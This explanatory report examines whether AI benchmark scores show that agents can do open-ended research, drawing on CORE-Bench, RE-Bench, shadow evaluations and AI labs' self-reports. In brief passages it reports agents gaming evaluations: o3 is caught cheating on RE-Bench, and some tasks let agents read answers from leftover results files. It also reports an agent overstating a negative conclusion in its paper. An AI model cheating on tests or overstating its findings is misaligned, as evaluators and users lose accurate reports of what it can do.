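Even when the tasks are sound and the score isn't inflated, a benchmark covers only work that somebody has already turned into a task. A benchmark task comes with a question, a measure of success, quick feedback and good reason to believe that a solution exists. In open research, people have to find the question and choose the measure themselves. They may wait months to learn whether an idea works, and they can't know in advance that there is anything to find. Critics therefore argue that success on benchmark tasks is weak evidence that an agent can do research.

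### The objection and what follows from it

Some benchmark builders say themselves that their tasks differ from open research, as Chan and colleagues do for MLE-bench. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) note in *CORE-Bench* that reproducing existing research is easier than doing new research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) add in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that an agent can't choose its hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question or recognise a dead end just by improving a score.

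Because these tasks differ from open research, a high score doesn't show that an agent can do open research. People who conclude that the agent can't do it need separate evidence, because an agent may have abilities that no benchmark tests. Whether benchmark progress predicts faster AI research is a separate question, which depends on how much of AI research is open.

Chan and colleagues also believed that a model that could solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. Medal rates on the benchmark have risen steeply since 2024, so there is now some evidence for testing this prediction.

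### Benchmarks that move towards research

Several benchmarks use tasks that are closer to research than Kaggle contests are, but each still supplies some of what a researcher would have to find. The table draws mainly on Kirgis and colleagues' survey of earlier evaluations.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench | Improves models on 13 machine-learning tasks | A simple working solution and the metric |
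| RE-Bench | Solves seven research-engineering problems | The problem, automatic scoring and a time limit |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduces results from 90 published papers | The papers' code and data, and set questions |
| PaperBench | Replicates published AI research | The paper, including its question, method and findings |
| RExBench | Implements 12 extensions to published AI papers | The hypotheses and instructions |
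| ResearchGym | Develops new methods for the problems in five recent papers | Data, baselines and test code, but not the original methods |

MLAgentBench gives the agent the most help. It supplies a working solution and a metric to improve, and according to Chan and colleagues, it counts an attempt as a success if the agent improves on that solution by at least 10%. MLE-bench also specifies the metric but doesn't supply a starting solution.

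RE-Bench gives human experts the same problems as the agents, so the two can be compared over different lengths of time. In the first published results, agents did better than experts when both had two hours, but the experts did better when both had 32. In November 2026, Tam and colleagues still described making good use of a long series of attempts as an open problem for agents.

The first RE-Bench results came from 2024 models, so they don't show the limits of current agents. Agents have since beaten human baselines on similar automatically scored problems. Kirgis and colleagues cite a report by the company Prime Intellect that its agents beat the human baseline on the NanoGPT speedrun. They also cite work in which parallel agents improved a method for training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. In both cases, developers were reporting on their own systems. In a more cautious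 test on the speedrun, METR found that agents were cheaper than people only up to a limited budget. High scores on RE-Bench also need checking, because METR often caught o3 cheating there.

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can rerun a study and get the same results. At the hardest level, the agent receives a paper's code, data and a short introductory file. It has to install the right software, work out which command to run, and answer questions such as what accuracy a neural network reached after its tenth round of training. Siegel and colleagues ran each study three times by hand. The agent's numbers have to fall within the range predicted from those runs, and one wrong answer fails the task.

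The 90 papers in CORE-Bench come from 5,090 packages of research code on the website CodeOcean. Its developers kept only studies that they could reproduce, whose code ran in under 45 minutes and whose results varied little between runs. In a 2022 reproduction challenge, by contrast, independent researchers fully reproduced only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data. A researcher who gets a different number from the published one has to work out whether the mistake is theirs or the paper's, whereas an agent on CORE-Bench can safely assume that the mistake is its own.

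PaperBench sets the harder task of replicating a paper, graded with a rubric, but the paper gives the agent the question, the method and the expected findings. In RExBench, agents go beyond the published results, but experts have already written the hypothesis for each extension. ResearchGym leaves more to the agent by hiding the method that the original researchers invented. However, the agent can still measure each idea against the supplied baselines, and the problems come from papers that had already reported a successful method.

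### Why open research is hard to grade

Benchmark builders fix the question and the measure largely so that they can check the results. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, point out that AI-generated discoveries are easiest to trust where software can verify them, as with mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Most research has no such checker. Of the 24 research systems they examined, 83% had publicly released code, but only 38% had publicly released random seeds or execution records that an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

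Some developers have instead used peer review to grade their systems. In 2025, the company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it under a prior agreement. Another company, Intology, reported that the main ACL conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

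Kirgis and colleagues give two reasons why a paper's acceptance in peer review is weak evidence of research ability. First, reviewers often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Second, developers can generate many papers cheaply and report only the accepted ones.

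### Agents on two unpublished research questions

In a method they call shadow evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question of a finished but unpublished paper and had the paper's authors review its output. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS.

One question was about models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from their training data. The agent had to use features specific to this type of model to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell, but not when the data changed harmlessly. The other question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers set during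 training.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. For each question, it had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for model use, credit for renting GPUs, and web access. It could have another copy of the model review its drafts.

The agent did all the engineering itself. It reviewed the literature, fixed faults in rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People's help was limited to repairing a bug in OpenClaw, handling practical matters such as passwords, extending the deadline and asking for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix.

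The authors nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality scored 2 and the one on the alarm scored 1.

The agent made most of its mistakes in choices that a benchmark's designers would have made for it. For the personality question, it picked five traits by hand, including formality and cheerfulness, and trained the model on text typical of each. It then measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. The score could rise because the model had picked up the vocabulary, even if its personality had changed little. Benchmark designers might have caught this problem when choosing the measure.

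For the alarm, the agent tested a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, confirmed from his own experience that the tested signals don't work, but he called the conclusion "a huge leap". The negative results were useful, but they didn't support the paper's main claim. The agent needed a finding for the paper it had to write, and it had no option to report that it had run out of good ideas.

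The agent could get feedback, but it had no score to raise. The reviewing copy of the model never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the same criticisms as the human reviewers. The agent responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. It also settled on its approach early. In the personality project, it planned to explore for 42 hours but chose a method after five. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

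Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, in case OpenClaw had limited the first model. This agent found real data that had changed over time, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial changes. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. The researchers found no original contribution in its paper either.

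Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers, and were co-authors of the study. The core team also discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These biases probably matter less for the clearest faults, such as concluding from a few failed signals that all possible ones would fail, which readers can judge for themselves.

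The lack of a human comparison is a larger gap. The original authors had months, and nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days. The study therefore shows that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, but not that they did worse than a person would have in six days. But the test was easier than open research in one respect, because the agents were given the question, along with background explaining why the problem mattered and why existing methods fell short.

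The results are fairly good evidence that these two agents couldn't do this kind of research unaided. They are only weak evidence against the prediction by Chan and colleagues, because Kirgis and colleagues didn't also run the agents on MLE-bench. Stronger models have appeared since. The study left out Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

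### Whether unusual solutions win contests

Part of the objection is that fixed tasks reward known methods. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, tested how original agents are when the goal is given. They ran GPT-5 in AIDE on ten MLE-bench contests, eight times each, and compared its solutions with 877 to 3,747 public human solutions per contest. Software found the most similar human solutions, and GPT-5 then rated from 0 to 4 how much the agent's approach differed from them.

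GPT-5's solutions averaged 1.42, compared with 0.74 for human solutions that reached gold-medal level. Yet only 17 of its 80 runs (21.25%) won any medal. Bhushan and colleagues conclude that agents can find unusual approaches but don't turn them into better results.

In a contest on recognising cassava diseases, for example, one run reached the highest novelty rating with its fourth solution, then refined that approach through six more solutions without meaningful improvement. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, also tended to settle on an approach early. The share of its classified reasoning steps that considered fundamentally different approaches fell from about 75% at the start of a run to about 25% by the end.

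The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the human solutions had all reached medal level, while the agent's included every one that ran successfully. Solutions that miss a medal may be more unusual than those that earn one, so including them could have raised the agent's average originality. People had also submitted their solutions after the contests ended, when they could read everyone else's methods, which would tend to make their work less original. Comparing only the agent's medal-winning runs with the human solutions would remove the first problem.

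The finding that novelty alone didn't raise GPT-5's scores is better supported. Changes in novelty from one solution to the next had almost no correlation with changes in performance (−0.02). But the correlation was also weak for human competitors (−0.11), so this doesn't show a weakness peculiar to agents. GPT-5 is also an old model by late 2026. Because the contests supplied the question and the metric, the study is relevant to inventing methods but not to choosing what to investigate.

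### What the laboratories report about their own research

AI companies have data on real research that outsiders lack. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings.

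This figure comes closer to the work in question than any benchmark, but it is hard to interpret. It depends on how Anthropic defines leading a piece of work and how accurately its models apply that definition. It also measures who did the work, not how good the work was or whether it took less time. The share could rise because Claude became better at research or because staff handed over more routine work.

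OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though its models were improving on other measures.

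At the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI said that the model had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that this isn't in the 81-page system card, the company's safety report on the model. Anthropic has cited Claude's rising success rate on open-ended programming sessions, as judged by a language model. These reports come from companies that benefit from a reputation for fast progress. They are evidence that agents do a growing share of research work inside the laboratories, but they don't show that agents can carry out open research alone.

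### When a low score rules something out

One reply to the objection is that benchmarks are useful for showing what agents can't do. Siegel and colleagues call reproducing published results a necessary step towards new research, because researchers often have to run earlier methods to show that a new one is better. An agent that can't reproduce published results probably can't do the rest of a research project either.

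This reasoning works only if the low score reflects the model's ability. On the hardest level of CORE-Bench, the best agent solved 21% of the tasks in 2024. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, solved 26.7% in CORE-Agent, the harness that came with the benchmark. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model at the same setting solved 84.6% in Codex, on a corrected set of tasks. A reader of the 2025 score could easily have concluded that GPT-5 couldn't reproduce most studies.

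The tasks differed between those two results, so the harness can't explain the whole gap. But Nadgir and colleagues also compared harnesses on the same tasks. GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved 51.3% of them in CORE-Agent and 94.9% in Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent, solving 100% there and 92.3% in Claude Code. Testing models in a single harness can therefore exaggerate the difference between them.

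Faults in the tasks could also make agents' scores too low or too high. Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 tasks in the old set, such as wrong answers in the key or studies that nobody could rerun as described. Another 20 tasks let agents take shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a results file already in the folder. Most of these problems appeared only when stronger agents got far enough to run into them.

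Scores on the corrected set are now too high to separate the best agents. Nadgir and colleagues also wrote 19 tasks from other fields, mostly engineering and physics, and two agents solved all of them. This suggests that the agents' skill extends beyond the original kinds of paper, but it is still skill at rerunning other people's work.

### How much faster research could become

Agents that only do engineering could still speed up research, because engineering takes up much of a researcher's time. Nadgir and colleagues tested one part of this work in a small randomised study, in which people reproduced results from 20 machine-learning and social-science papers with or without an agent's help. Those with an agent took about half as long. The true gain was probably larger, because about a fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit before the person had finished.

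The effect on a whole project depends on how much of it agents speed up. If a share *s* of the time goes into engineering, and agents make that part *k* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

If engineering takes half of a research project's time and agents double its speed, the project runs 1.33 times as fast. If agents make engineering instantaneous, the project still runs only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. An agent could therefore reach 100% on every engineering benchmark without a comparable speed-up in research. This calculation leaves out the possibility that researchers may use faster engineering to run many more experiments and rely less on choosing the right one.

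That possibility matters most where the goal is itself a number. Tam and colleagues tested an agent running GPT-6 Sol on KernelBench, where the task is to write fast programs for GPUs. The agent produced correct programs that beat the standard version on 47 of 50 problems. Such programs are meant to be fast, so the score is close to the benefit a user would get. Tam and colleagues also note that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that generates and tests programs, has sped up the training of the models it runs on.

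The disagreement depends largely on how much of AI development consists of raising well-specified numbers. If most progress comes from this, agents could speed it up greatly without being able to do the work in the shadow evaluations. High benchmark scores will matter much less if progress depends on finding new questions and recognising bad experiments. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much progress comes from each kind of work, and that the skills they tested may not be the ones that limit the pace of AI development.

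Critics also argue that agents have reached the top of one benchmark after another without a matching speed-up in research. Naam's reading of OpenAI's data supports this, as does the finding that AI has increased coding activity far more than software releases. But companies may take time to change how they work, and a shortage of computing power can hold up experiments however quickly agents write the code. The missing speed-up is therefore evidence against the claim that benchmark scores translate directly into faster research, but much weaker evidence about what agents could do in a laboratory that organised its work around them.
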